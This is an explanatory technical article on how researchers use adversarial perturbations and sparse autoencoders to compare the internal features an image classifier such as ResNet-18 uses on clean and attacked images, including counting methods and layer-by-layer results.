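# Using adversarial perturbations to study which features and pathways an image classifier uses

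## Classifiers, features and adversarial perturbations

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. For most images that a classifier labels correctly, there is an almost identical image that it labels wrongly. Anyone with access to the network's weights can find one by computing a small change to the pixels, often too small for a person to see. This change is called an adversarial perturbation. Attackers can use perturbations to fool a classifier, and researchers also use them to study how it works. To do this, researchers run the network on the clean image and the perturbed one, then compare the values it computes internally. Because the inputs are nearly the same but the labels differ, these values must diverge somewhere between input and output. Researchers use the differences to draw conclusions about how the network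 processes images, including whether perturbed images follow different pathways from clean ones.

### From pixels to class scores

Much of this research uses ResNet-18, an 18-layer network from the family that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. Its input is a crop of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer has 64 filters, which are small grids of weights, 7 pixels on a side. For each filter, the layer multiplies the pixel values in a patch of the image by the corresponding weights and adds up the products, then moves on to the next patch. The sums form a map, called a channel, that shows how well each part of the image matches the filter's pattern. A function called the ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero.

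Four further stages each repeat the operation on the previous stage's output. The maps shrink from 56 by 56 positions to 7 by 7, while the number of channels grows from 64 through 128 and 256 to 512. After the last stage, the network averages each channel over its 49 positions to produce a vector h of 512 numbers. The final layer has one weight vector for each class, or 1,000 for the standard ImageNet collection of photographs. The score for class c is the dot product of its weight vector and h, which is calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, and the network outputs the class with the highest probability.

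A layer's activation is the vector it outputs for a given input. In the convolutional stages, each position on the map has its own vector, with one entry per channel. A single entry is a neuron, or unit, and the length of the vector is the layer's width. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) supplies some of the main measurements on attacked ResNet-18s. It gives widths of 256 to 2,048 channels for the four stages, but in the table that He and colleagues published, those widths belong to the versions with 50 layers or more.

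A loss function J measures how badly the network does on a labelled image, and is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. During training, the program computes the gradient of J with respect to the weights, which shows how J would respond to a small change in each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce J. The same calculation can give the gradient with respect to the pixels, which the attacks described below use.

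### Features, superposition and interference

Some neurons in an image classifier respond to one recognisable property of the image, while others respond to several unrelated ones. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the neurons of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, and found families that respond to curved edges, each member to a different orientation. They also describe a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When they generated images to excite it, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no subtle resemblance linking the cats to the cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

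For this reason they usually look for features among directions rather than single neurons. A feature is a direction in a layer's activation space that stands for one property of the input. It may lie along a single neuron's axis, but in general it is a particular mixture of many neurons. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i and aᵢ is how strongly the feature is present, the activation is approximately a weighted sum:

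h ≈ Σ aᵢ vᵢ

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, explain that this implies that if two images differ mainly in feature j, by an amount k, their activations should differ by about k times vⱼ. Only the step from feature amounts to activations is linear. Computing how much "dog snout" an image contains can take many nonlinear layers.

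Defining a property is harder. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. "Any function of the input" includes arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. "Any property a human can understand" excludes properties that a network has learned but people have not discovered. They preferred a third definition, a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, but admitted that it is slightly circular. A property also doesn't have to be a direction. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that some networks arrange concepts of time in circles. The weighted sum is a working assumption, and any measurement that relies on it depends on how well it holds.

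The leading explanation for why a network mixes unrelated properties in one neuron is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the feature directions overlap. A space of n dimensions can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. The final layer of ResNet-18 has to use this extra room because, as Stevinson and colleagues note, it computes 1,000 class scores from 512 dimensions. Their definition of superposition also requires that the strength of each feature be approximately recoverable from the activation, since otherwise the layer has lost information. Polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways. Bereska and colleagues mention features that happen to sit at an angle to the neurons, and noise during training that leads the network to spread one feature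 over several neurons as a safeguard. A neuron that responds to cats and cars is therefore weak evidence of superposition by itself.

Overlap has a cost. To read off feature j, one projects the activation onto vⱼ. If all the directions have length one, the result is

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ·vᵢ)

where the sum runs over every feature i other than j. The term aⱼ is the feature's true strength. The sum is interference, the unwanted change in one feature's reading caused by activating other features whose directions overlap with it.

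Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When every feature was present all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, neighbours are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31. Turning on one feature at full strength therefore produces a reading of 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, even though neither is present. The network can remove these false readings by subtracting a little more than 0.31 from each reading and applying a ReLU. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are active at full strength, its false reading is 0.62, and part of it remains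 after this step.

When most features are absent from most images, features that interfere with each other are rarely present together, so superposition does little harm on ordinary data. An attacker is not limited to ordinary data, which is why some researchers suspect that interference is a cause of adversarial vulnerability.

### Sparse autoencoders

A trained classifier doesn't come with a list of its features, so researchers have to estimate them, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small separate network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Bereska and colleagues use the plain version, which works as follows.

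The SAE takes an activation h with N numbers. Its encoder multiplies h by a matrix of weights and adds a constant to each result, which gives D numbers, where D is larger than N. Each of the D numbers belongs to one candidate feature. A ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the code is

z = ReLU(W h + b)

The dictionary holds a vector dᵢ of length N for each candidate. The SAE multiplies each dictionary vector by the matching entry of the code and adds the results to get a reconstruction:

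h′ = Σ zᵢ dᵢ

This has the same form as the weighted sum of features above, with zᵢ as an estimate of aᵢ and dᵢ as an estimate of vᵢ. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to minimise

‖h − h′‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the SAE's code. Without this penalty, a dictionary larger than the layer could reconstruct any activation from many entries at once, and no entry would need to mean anything in particular. The penalty keeps most entries at zero on any one input, because using an entry lowers the loss only if it improves the reconstruction by more than it adds to the penalty. The setting λ controls how much the penalty counts relative to the reconstruction error.

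The experimenter chooses the size of the dictionary. In experiments on attacks, Bereska and colleagues gave the SAE four dictionary entries per dimension of the layer, and Gorton and Lewis gave it eight. For a layer with 512 channels, that makes 2,048 or 4,096 candidate features.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can find structure in image classifiers that is hard to see in single neurons. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the early layers of the network that Olah and colleagues had studied. The SAEs found curve detectors that were missing from the known family and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. Still, an SAE feature is an estimate made by a second network, which has its own faults. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that up to 90% of the features in a large SAE can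 stop activating entirely unless training includes steps to prevent this.

Gao and colleagues also object to the L1 penalty. It is an imperfect proxy for the number of active features, which is what the experimenter wants to limit, and it pushes every active value towards zero, including those that should be large. The experimenter also has to try different values of λ to get the desired number of active features. Their alternative, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty. It keeps the k largest entries after the encoder step, sets the others to zero and is trained on reconstruction error alone. The experimenter chooses k before training, so SAEs are easy to compare at equal sparsity. On the language models GPT-2 small and GPT-4, TopK SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than ReLU SAEs with the same number of active features. Gao and colleagues did not test image classifiers.

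A TopK SAE with k set to 32 marks 32 features as active on both a clean image and its attacked copy, whatever the attack has done. It can show which features changed and whether the activation became harder to reconstruct, but not whether the attack activated more features. Measuring that requires an SAE in which the number of active features can vary, such as a ReLU SAE. Researchers can then average this number over many inputs to get a quantity known as L0. Gorton and Lewis trained both kinds. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced a compromise that fixes the total number of active features for a whole batch of inputs, so that one input may use more features than another.

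### Attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input x′ that is close to an original input x but that the classifier labels differently, although a person would give both the same label. The attacker accepts any wrong label in an untargeted attack but chooses a specific one in advance in a targeted attack. The two inputs count as close if the perturbation δ = x′ − x has size at most ε, the perturbation budget, in a stated norm. Under the max norm (L∞), no pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the Euclidean norm (L2), the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε.

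A perturbation budget is hard to interpret without knowing which norm it uses. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 150,528 values of a ResNet-18 input by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, produces a perturbation with a size of about 0.004 in the max norm and about 1.5 in the Euclidean norm.

The simplest attack in common use comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

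x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label and ∇ₓJ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attack raises each pixel value by ε if that would increase the loss, and lowers it by ε otherwise. An ε of 0.007, roughly the smallest 8-bit step after the network's rescaling, was enough to change InceptionV1's label for an ImageNet photograph.

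Goodfellow and colleagues explained why small perturbations are enough by considering a single weighted sum over n inputs, with weights of average size m. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by ε times m times n. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than ε. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, changing one pixel value by 1/255 moves the sum by about 0.00004, while changing all 150,528 values by the same amount, each in the direction of its weight's sign, moves it by about 6. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

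FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and relies on the loss rising in a nearly straight line from there to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh at each one:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + s · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

The step size is s. The projection Π brings the image back within the budget whenever a step carries it outside. Under the max norm, it only resets any pixel value that has moved too far to the nearest permitted value. Stevinson and colleagues, for instance, ran 50 steps of size ε/4 and repeated the search from five starting points. PGD is a stronger attack than FGSM, so a study that uses only FGSM may miss internal changes that a more thorough search would produce.

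Adversarial training uses the same attacks while the network is learning. It trains the network to classify perturbed images with their original, correct labels, and generates new perturbations as the weights change. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM images. On handwritten digits, with a large budget of 0.25, this cut the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. These early results were for a one-step attack on an easy task, and later studies mostly train against PGD. A network trained this way is called a robust model, but its robustness is always relative to some norm and budget. Gorton and Lewis examined robust ResNet-18s trained with Euclidean budgets of 1, 3 and 5, and used an ordinary network as the case with a budget of 0.

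### What "a different pathway" can mean

With these tools, a researcher can add a tiny adversarial perturbation to a photograph, pass both versions through the classifier and decompose each layer's activation into SAE features. If the classifier's answer changes, the researcher can then ask which features changed with it and whether the perturbed image took a different path through the network.

ResNet-18 does not literally send different images along different routes. Every image passes through all the layers, and He and colleagues stress that the shortcut connections, which carry a block's input past the block and add it to the output, never close. A "different pathway" must therefore mean something less literal, and researchers have used the term for at least three things.

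The weakest claim is that the attacked image activates a different set of features. Comparing SAE codes tests this directly, but it does not show that the new features contributed to the wrong answer. A feature can activate strongly in one layer and have almost no effect on the next because of that layer's weights. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) similarly notes that the most active neurons are not always the ones a prediction depends on.

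A stronger claim, which concerns the weights as well as the activity, is that a different set of units and connections carried the image's influence to the output. Olah and colleagues call a set of features and the weighted connections between them a "circuit". *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (2019) describes an "effective path" for a single image, traced backwards from the predicted class, layer by layer, through the neurons and connections that mattered most. *Ptolemy* (2020) merges the paths of many correctly classified images into one path per class, and treats an image as attacked if its path departs from the usual path of its predicted class. Two images can have different paths and still share most of their units.

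The strongest claim is that the network contains a separable part that handles one kind of input, so that someone could remove it without affecting how the network handles other kinds. Testing this requires deleting the part and running the network again. A list of active features or a traced path cannot establish the claim, because both only describe what happened in the intact network on the inputs studied. Suppose a set of connections carries the influence of attacked images, and deleting it stops the attack from working. If the network then also fails on clean photographs of dogs, the attack was using connections that the network needs for ordinary images. The pathway is specialised for attacked images only if the network still classifies clean images as well as before.

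## How active features are counted and compared

To test whether an attack activates different features, a researcher chooses a layer and trains an SAE for it or uses an existing one. The researcher then attacks images that the network classifies correctly and keeps the attacks that succeed. The SAE encodes the clean and perturbed versions of each image, and the researcher compares the two codes. Different choices at these steps can give quite different counts for the same network.

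### Choosing a layer and an SAE

The effect of a perturbation has to grow between the pixels and the class scores, so comparing features in one layer shows only one stage of that growth. Gorton and Lewis counted features after ResNet-18's first convolution and after each of its four later stages. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses only the penultimate layer, following earlier advice to place SAEs near the end of a network. Features in a late layer are close to the decision and easier to relate to the label, but they can't show where in the network the original and perturbed images began to diverge.

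Bereska and colleagues trained their own SAEs, one for each layer, on 10,000 samples from the test set with an L1 penalty of 0.1. Stevinson and colleagues used pretrained SAEs from a public collection called Prisma. They studied the image half of a CLIP model, a 12-layer vision transformer trained to match images with captions. The SAEs expand its 768-dimensional activations into 49,152 candidate features, 64 for every dimension. Using pretrained SAEs saves a great deal of computation, but researchers then can't choose the dictionary size, sparsity setting or training data.

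Comparing individual features requires both codes to come from the same SAE, because feature 17 of one SAE has no particular relation to feature 17 of another. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that SAEs for language models learn different features even when only the random seed changes. Agreement between SAEs decreases with larger dictionaries and increases with longer training.

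Results can be more stable when they don't depend on which individual features an autoencoder learns. *SALVE* (2025) describes ten autoencoders with different seeds that learned distinct sets of features from one classifier. When the experimenters suppressed the main feature for a class, accuracy fell along nearly the same curve for all ten. This doesn't prove that counts are equally stable, so it is safer to repeat a count with several SAEs and report the spread. Bereska and colleagues did this in their stability tests, with three to five SAEs per configuration.

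The count also depends on the SAE's training data. An SAE trained only on clean images has dictionary entries for the patterns in those images. If a perturbed activation points in a direction that the dictionary lacks, the SAE can only approximate it by combining existing entries, so the count may rise even though the network represents no more features than before. Training the SAE on perturbed images as well might give it entries for those directions, and the same attack would then produce a lower count. Bereska and colleagues warn that a mismatch between the SAE's training data and the data under study systematically biases the measurement.

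The scale of the activations also affects the number of active features. If every activation in a layer doubles, the squared reconstruction error grows fourfold but the L1 penalty only doubles. This makes the penalty weaker relative to the error, so the SAE tends to use more features. Gorton and Lewis found that networks with different amounts of adversarial training had slightly different activation statistics, so they standardised the activations before training the SAE, subtracting each network's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A comparison of clean and perturbed images within one network needs to use the same mean and standard deviation for both sets, because standardising them separately would remove part of the change the researcher wants to measure.

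### Attacked images and the noise control

Stevinson and colleagues collected 10,000 pairs, each made up of an original image and a successfully attacked copy, with each perturbation limited to 0.02 in the max norm. The classifier is right on about 70% of ImageNet images, but its accuracy was 1.00 on these originals and 0.00 on the attacked copies, because the pairs include only images that it classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after. An image that the classifier already gets wrong has no correct label for the attack to change, and a failed attack leaves no change of label to explain. They also checked that the attacks still worked when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the activation, since an SAE that filtered out the perturbation would hide its effects.

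Because of this selection, the conclusions apply only to images on which the attack succeeded. A weaker attack succeeds on fewer images, probably the easier ones, so two attacks are best compared on images where both succeed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) similarly recommends comparing attacks image by image instead of by their average success over the dataset.

Even with well-chosen pairs, a difference between the two codes may be unrelated to the wrong answer. Any change to the pixels changes the activations, and usually the SAE code too. To measure how much change to expect without an adversarial direction, researchers add random noise of the same size as the attack to the same clean images and encode those as well. In the experiment by Stevinson and colleagues, accuracy on noisy images was 0.98. If noise and attack change the count by the same amount, that change can't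 explain why only the attack fools the classifier.

Whether two perturbations are the same size depends on the norm. If an FGSM attack shifts every value of a ResNet-18 input by 0.02, its Euclidean size is about 7.8. Noise drawn evenly from the range −0.02 to 0.02 has the same budget in the max norm, but its Euclidean size is only about 4.5. A researcher can make noise that matches the attack in both norms by randomly flipping the sign of each pixel's change.

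Noise doesn't control for the change of label, however. When the network classifies a perturbed photograph of a dog as a goldfish, goldfish features may be active because classifying any image as a goldfish involves them. Clean photographs of goldfish are the natural comparison for that part of the difference.

### How the attack, budget and threshold affect the count

In the last stage of ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis counted an average of 126 active features on clean images, 128 under FGSM and 351 under PGD. With FGSM alone, attacks would have seemed to barely affect the number of active features there. Failed attacks can widen the gap between two attacks' averages, because an average over all attacked images includes those whose label never changed. The stopping rule can also widen it, because PGD usually runs for a fixed number of steps and keeps raising the loss after the label has changed.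 The image it returns may therefore lie well beyond the point where the classifier first made a mistake.

The budget also changes which images are in the sample. With a small budget, an attack succeeds mainly on images the classifier was already close to getting wrong. With a large one, it succeeds on nearly every image, but the perturbation may be visible and the network may be responding to a damaged picture. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests plotting the success rate against the budget and checking that it rises to 100%. If it doesn't, the attack is probably not searching properly, and feature counts from it will understate the effect of a better attack.

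PGD's steps have to be large enough for the budget. Bereska and colleagues list budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they used ten steps of 2/255, which can change a pixel value by at most 0.078 in total. A search that starts from the clean image would never reach the smallest budget, so raising the budget would not change the attack.

The researcher must also decide when a feature counts as active. A ReLU sets many entries of the code to exactly zero, so the simplest rule is to count everything above zero. That gives a feature with an activation of 0.0001 the same weight as one with an activation of 5. Stevinson and colleagues ran their comparison with a threshold of 0.1, which picks out the strongly active features, and again with 0.001. If an attack raises 50 silent features to 0.01 each, they count as newly active only at the lower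 threshold. A threshold of 0.1 is also stricter in an SAE whose activations are on a smaller scale. A finding that holds at both thresholds is more convincing than one that holds at only one.

### Positions in a convolutional layer

A convolutional layer has one activation vector per position, so a single image yields 3,136 vectors in the first of ResNet-18's four residual stages and 49 in the last. Researchers usually treat each position as a separate sample, and the SAE encodes the channel values at every position with the same dictionary. Bereska and colleagues calculate how much a layer uses a feature by adding up the feature's activation over all images and positions. An edge detector that responds in forty places therefore counts as one feature that the layer uses a lot.

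*The Deepfake Detective* (Sahoo and Junkin, 2025) instead joins the whole grid into one long vector, for feature maps in a network that separates real faces from fake ones. The same edge then occupies different entries on the left and right of the image, and an SAE has to learn each case separately. Treating positions as samples avoids this duplication because a convolution applies the same filters everywhere.

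The meaning of a count depends on whether it covers one position or the whole image. If 30 features are active at each of 49 positions, the average per position is 30, but the image as a whole may involve anything from 30 features to 1,470. Papers need to state which number they report. The positions are also not independent observations, since neighbouring ones respond to overlapping parts of the image. A thousand images give 49,000 vectors in the last stage, but much less evidence than 49,000 independent vectors would. Averaging within each image first, then calculating the uncertainty across images, avoids overstating the precision.

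Most positions show background, where activations tend to be small, and researchers disagree about how often to sample these positions. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) takes one random position from each of a million images, because always using the centre would favour whatever photographers put there. Gorton sampled ten positions per image, with a higher chance of choosing those with large activations, to save computing. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes SAEs trained only on the ten positions with the largest activations in each image. Such an SAE has learned mainly from foreground objects, so when it is applied to a full grid, it has to encode many background positions unlike anything in its training data.

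### Counting features and measuring overlap

Let zᵢₛ be the activation of feature i on sample s, and τ the threshold. With S samples, L0 is the average number of features above the threshold:

L0 = (1/S) Σₛ (number of features i with zᵢₛ > τ)

Another measure is the number of features that are active anywhere in the dataset. Sahoo and Junkin count a feature if its largest activation over all images exceeds a small threshold. One image is enough for a feature to count, so adding images can raise this number but never lower it. Comparing 1,000 perturbed images with 10,000 clean ones would therefore make the perturbed images appear to activate fewer features, even if the attack had changed nothing. L0 doesn't have this problem because it is an average.

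Sahoo and Junkin also record each feature's activation frequency, the fraction of images on which it is active. These frequencies add up to L0, so an L0 of 30 may come from 30 features that are active on every image or from 3,000 features each active on 1% of them.

Neither count identifies the features. For that, the researcher takes the set A of features active on the clean image and the set B of features active on the perturbed one, and calculates their Jaccard overlap:

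J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity of two sets of active features is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have no features in common.

The Jaccard overlap falls whether an attack replaces features or only adds them. Suppose a clean image activates 100 features. If the perturbed version activates the same 100 and 180 more, the overlap is 100/280, or 0.36. If the attack instead replaces 47 of the original features with 47 others, the overlap is 53/147, which is also 0.36.

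*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares clean and altered prompts given to language models, adds two fractions that distinguish these cases. The newly active fraction is the share of B that is not in A, and the inactive fraction is the share of A that is not in B. In the example, the inactive fraction is 0 when the attack only adds features and 0.47 when it replaces some. The inactive fraction is undefined if no feature is active on the clean image, and the Jaccard overlap is undefined if no feature is active on either version. This can happen with a high threshold, and the researcher has to report how many pairs are excluded as a result.

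A Jaccard value also needs a baseline. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the measure to compare the sets of inputs on which two features are active, instead of the sets of features active on two inputs. It estimates chance overlap by drawing 20 random sets of the same size as each feature's own. Random sets often scored below 0.1, the cut-off for calling a feature new, because rarely active features seldom coincide. For comparing clean and perturbed images, a more useful baseline is the overlap between clean and noisy versions of the same image, which shows how many features stay active after a harmless change.

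Some researchers avoid thresholds by comparing only the strongest features. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures the fraction of the k most active features that two codes share. This measure ignores weak activity, but it can't show a change in the number of active features because k is the same for both codes.

A researcher can find out which features an attack affects by checking each feature in the dictionary separately. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a method for models that take both images and text. The method scores each feature on every image, then subtracts the feature's average score on clean images from its average on attacked ones. The features with the largest differences are then used to detect new attacks. In a dictionary of thousands of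 features, some will differ by chance, so the top-ranked features need to be checked on images that weren't used to select them.

### The effective number of features

L0 treats strong and weak features alike. Bereska and colleagues wanted a measure that gives more weight to the features a layer uses most, and they borrowed one from information theory. For each feature, they add up its activation over the whole dataset and divide by the total for all features:

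pᵢ = Σₛ zᵢₛ / Σⱼ Σₛ zⱼₛ

The shares pᵢ add up to 1, so one can calculate their entropy, which is large when the activation is spread evenly and zero when one feature has all of it:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy:

F = exp(H(p))

F equals k when k features have equal shares, and is less than k when their shares are unequal. It always lies between 1 and the size of the dictionary.

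For example, if an input activates four features with shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, L0 is 4, but the entropy is about 0.168, so F is about 1.18. Measured by F, the layer is using little more than one feature. An attack that switched on the three weak features without changing the strong one would raise L0 from 1 to 4 but F only from 1 to about 1.18.

Whether 4 or 1.18 is the better count depends on how much the weak features affect the rest of the network. Using F means assuming that a feature's importance is proportional to its activation. Bereska and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing to the L1 penalty, which discourages large activations that do little to improve the reconstruction. But a feature that contributes little to the reconstruction may still have an important effect on the next layer.

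F is one of the Hill numbers, a family of measures that ecologists use to count the species in a habitat. A setting q controls how much rare species matter. With q = 0, every species counts equally, so for features the result is the number active at least once. F is the case q = 1. With q = 2, common species count for even more, and the four shares above give 1.06. In a layer of the language model Pythia-70M, Bereska and colleagues found that about 21,000 SAE features were active at least once, but F was 5,600. However, a figure caption in the same paper gives the layer's peak as 10,000.

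F depends only on shares, so doubling every activation leaves it unchanged, but rescaling a single feature changes it. In some SAEs, a feature with a long dictionary vector and a small activation contributes as much to the reconstruction as one with a short vector and a large activation. Gorton dealt with this by multiplying each activation by the length of its dictionary vector. Bereska and colleagues used the same weights for the encoder and the dictionary, which prevents the two from changing size independently.

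Bereska and colleagues measure superposition by dividing F by N, the number of neurons in the layer (or channels, in a convolutional layer). They interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the same features without interference, so a ratio above 1 means that the layer is in superposition. At a ratio of 2, the layer would need twice as many neurons to carry its features without interference.

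They derive this reading from Shannon's source coding theorem, which sets a lower limit on the average length of messages that identify outcomes drawn from a known distribution. A layer instead has to represent several features at once, each with its own strength. If the four features in the illustration vary independently, a layer with two neurons can't give them four perpendicular directions, so some must interfere. Yet F/N is 1.18/2, or 0.59, which means no superposition under the formula.

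*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a stricter measure, the packing degree, which is the largest number of overlapping features per dimension that a single decoder can recover to within a stated error. The packing degree depends on the type of decoder. If two rarely active features point in opposite directions along one dimension, a ReLU decoder can recover both almost perfectly, while a linear decoder explains at most half of the variance of each. Calculating a packing degree requires knowing the true features, and nobody knows these for a trained image classifier. F/N can be calculated for any layer that has an SAE, but it doesn't measure whether features overlap or can be recovered. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F/N to compare networks under identical SAE settings, not as a literal count of features. They use it this way to compare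 networks with and without adversarial training.

### How well F recovers a known answer

To test F, Bereska and colleagues needed networks whose features they already knew, so they trained 100 of the toy models that Elhage and colleagues had introduced. Each was trained to compress 20 features into 5 neurons and then recover them. The probability that a feature was absent ranged from 0.1% to 99.9%, so some models had almost no superposition and others had a lot. For each model, the researchers calculated reference values from the weights. Then, without using the weights, they trained an SAE with 40 dictionary entries on 10,000 of the model's activations and calculated F from the SAE's output, as they would for a real network.

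The results had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values. An older measure, based on the total size of the weights, failed on the SAE, giving values of 0.1 to 0.7 where the expected range was 1 to 4.

A correlation of 0.94 shows that F rises and falls with superposition in these models. It doesn't show that F's values are accurate, because a measure that always gave half the true value would also have a perfect correlation. The models covered almost the whole range of sparsity, which makes a high correlation easier to get than it would be among similar networks. Toy models also satisfy the assumption that activations are weighted sums of features, because they are designed that way.

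F might also depend more on the SAE than on the network. An SAE with a larger dictionary may replace one feature with several narrower ones, such as "dog ear" with "pointed dog ear" and "floppy dog ear", which researchers call feature splitting. If splitting continued without limit, F would keep rising with the size of the dictionary.

Bereska and colleagues checked this on a network with 64 hidden neurons. The network received 12 bits in three groups of four, plus a signal that selected one group, and had to decide whether that group contained an odd or even number of ones. They tried dictionaries from half to 16 times the layer's width. With an L1 penalty of 0.1 or 1, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, F kept rising over the whole range, and with a penalty of 10, the SAE suppressed the features altogether.

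A count that levels off is less likely to be an artefact of dictionary size, but the level still depends on the other SAE settings. The penalty value of 0.1 comes from one small network on an artificial task. The effect of the penalty depends on the scale of the activations, so the same value may be too weak or too strong for a layer of an image classifier. Repeating the dictionary test on that layer would show whether the value suits it.

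### Equal counts from different features

F is computed from each feature's share of the total activation across all samples, so it doesn't show how the features are distributed among the samples. Suppose a dataset has two images, and one activates only feature 1 while the other activates only feature 2, equally strongly. Each feature has half of the total activation, so F is 2. If both images instead activate both features equally, the shares are the same and F is still 2. L0 differs between the two datasets, since it is 1 for the first and 2 for the second. The Jaccard overlap between the images also differs, since it is 0 for the first dataset and 1 for the second.

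The same limitation matters more when comparing clean and perturbed images. Suppose every clean image activates features 1 and 2 equally, and every perturbed image activates features 3 and 4 equally. L0 and F are both 2 for each group. The Jaccard overlap is 0 because the attack replaced every active feature, but a researcher who compared only the counts would conclude that the attack had no effect.

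The researcher can detect the replacement by also calculating F for the two groups together. Averaging the two sets of shares with equal weight gives each of the four features a share of one quarter, so F is 4. If the perturbed images had also used features 1 and 2, F for the mixture would have stayed at 2. When both groups have the same F, the mixture's F ranges from that value, if their shares are identical, to twice that value, if they have no features in common. The researcher has to average shares rather than raw activations, because otherwise the group with the larger total activation would have more weight in the mixture.

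Counts and overlap measure different things, and a large change in one is little evidence of a change in the other. Gorton and Lewis found that PGD raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. The attacked images could have kept all their original features and gained 225 on average, or lost all of them and gained an average of 351 others.

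## What changes inside a trained classifier when an image is attacked

Only a few studies have compared what happens inside fully trained networks when they process clean and attacked images. Some researchers counted active features, while others looked for particular features or concepts that appear when an image is attacked. The largest count covers an ImageNet classifier.

### Counts by layer in ResNet-18

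The rise from 126 to 351 active features under PGD occurs in the last stage of ResNet-18. Gorton and Lewis also counted features at four earlier points, using 100,000 images for each condition. In the table below, conv1 is the first convolution and layers 1 to 4 are the four residual stages. The last two columns show each attacked count divided by the clean count.

| Layer | Clean L0 | FGSM L0 | PGD L0 | FGSM / clean | PGD / clean |
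|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| layer 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 1.29 | 1.28 |
| layer 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| layer 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 | 1.03 | 1.39 |
| layer 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 | 1.02 | 2.79 |

FGSM has its largest effect near the input and almost none in layer 4. PGD has a moderate effect up to layer 3 and a very large one in layer 4. At conv1, PGD adds fewer features than FGSM, although it is the stronger attack. This may be because FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the whole budget, while PGD can change many values by less. If both attacks had the same budget, the FGSM images would differ more from the originals in total, and the first convolution responds directly to the pixels.

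Gorton and Lewis's description of the FGSM results differs slightly from their table. They write that the count rises by a factor of 1.3 at conv1, stays at similar levels through layers 1 to 3 and drops to near the clean level in layer 4. In the table, most of the drop has already happened by layer 2, where the count is 10% above the clean level, and by layer 3 it is only 3% above. Their description of PGD matches the table. In September 2025, they corrected a bug in the code for their graph of these ratios. The bug had exaggerated the difference between clean and attacked images, so earlier copies of the graph are unreliable.

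With so many images, the averages are very precise. The standard error of the clean count in layer 4 is about 0.07, so even FGSM's increase of two features is too large to be sampling error. Multiplying each standard error by the square root of 100,000, the number of images, gives the standard deviation between images. In layer 4, this is about 22 for clean images and 36 for PGD images. Since the two averages are 225 apart, the two groups should hardly overlap. The clean and FGSM counts overlap almost completely.

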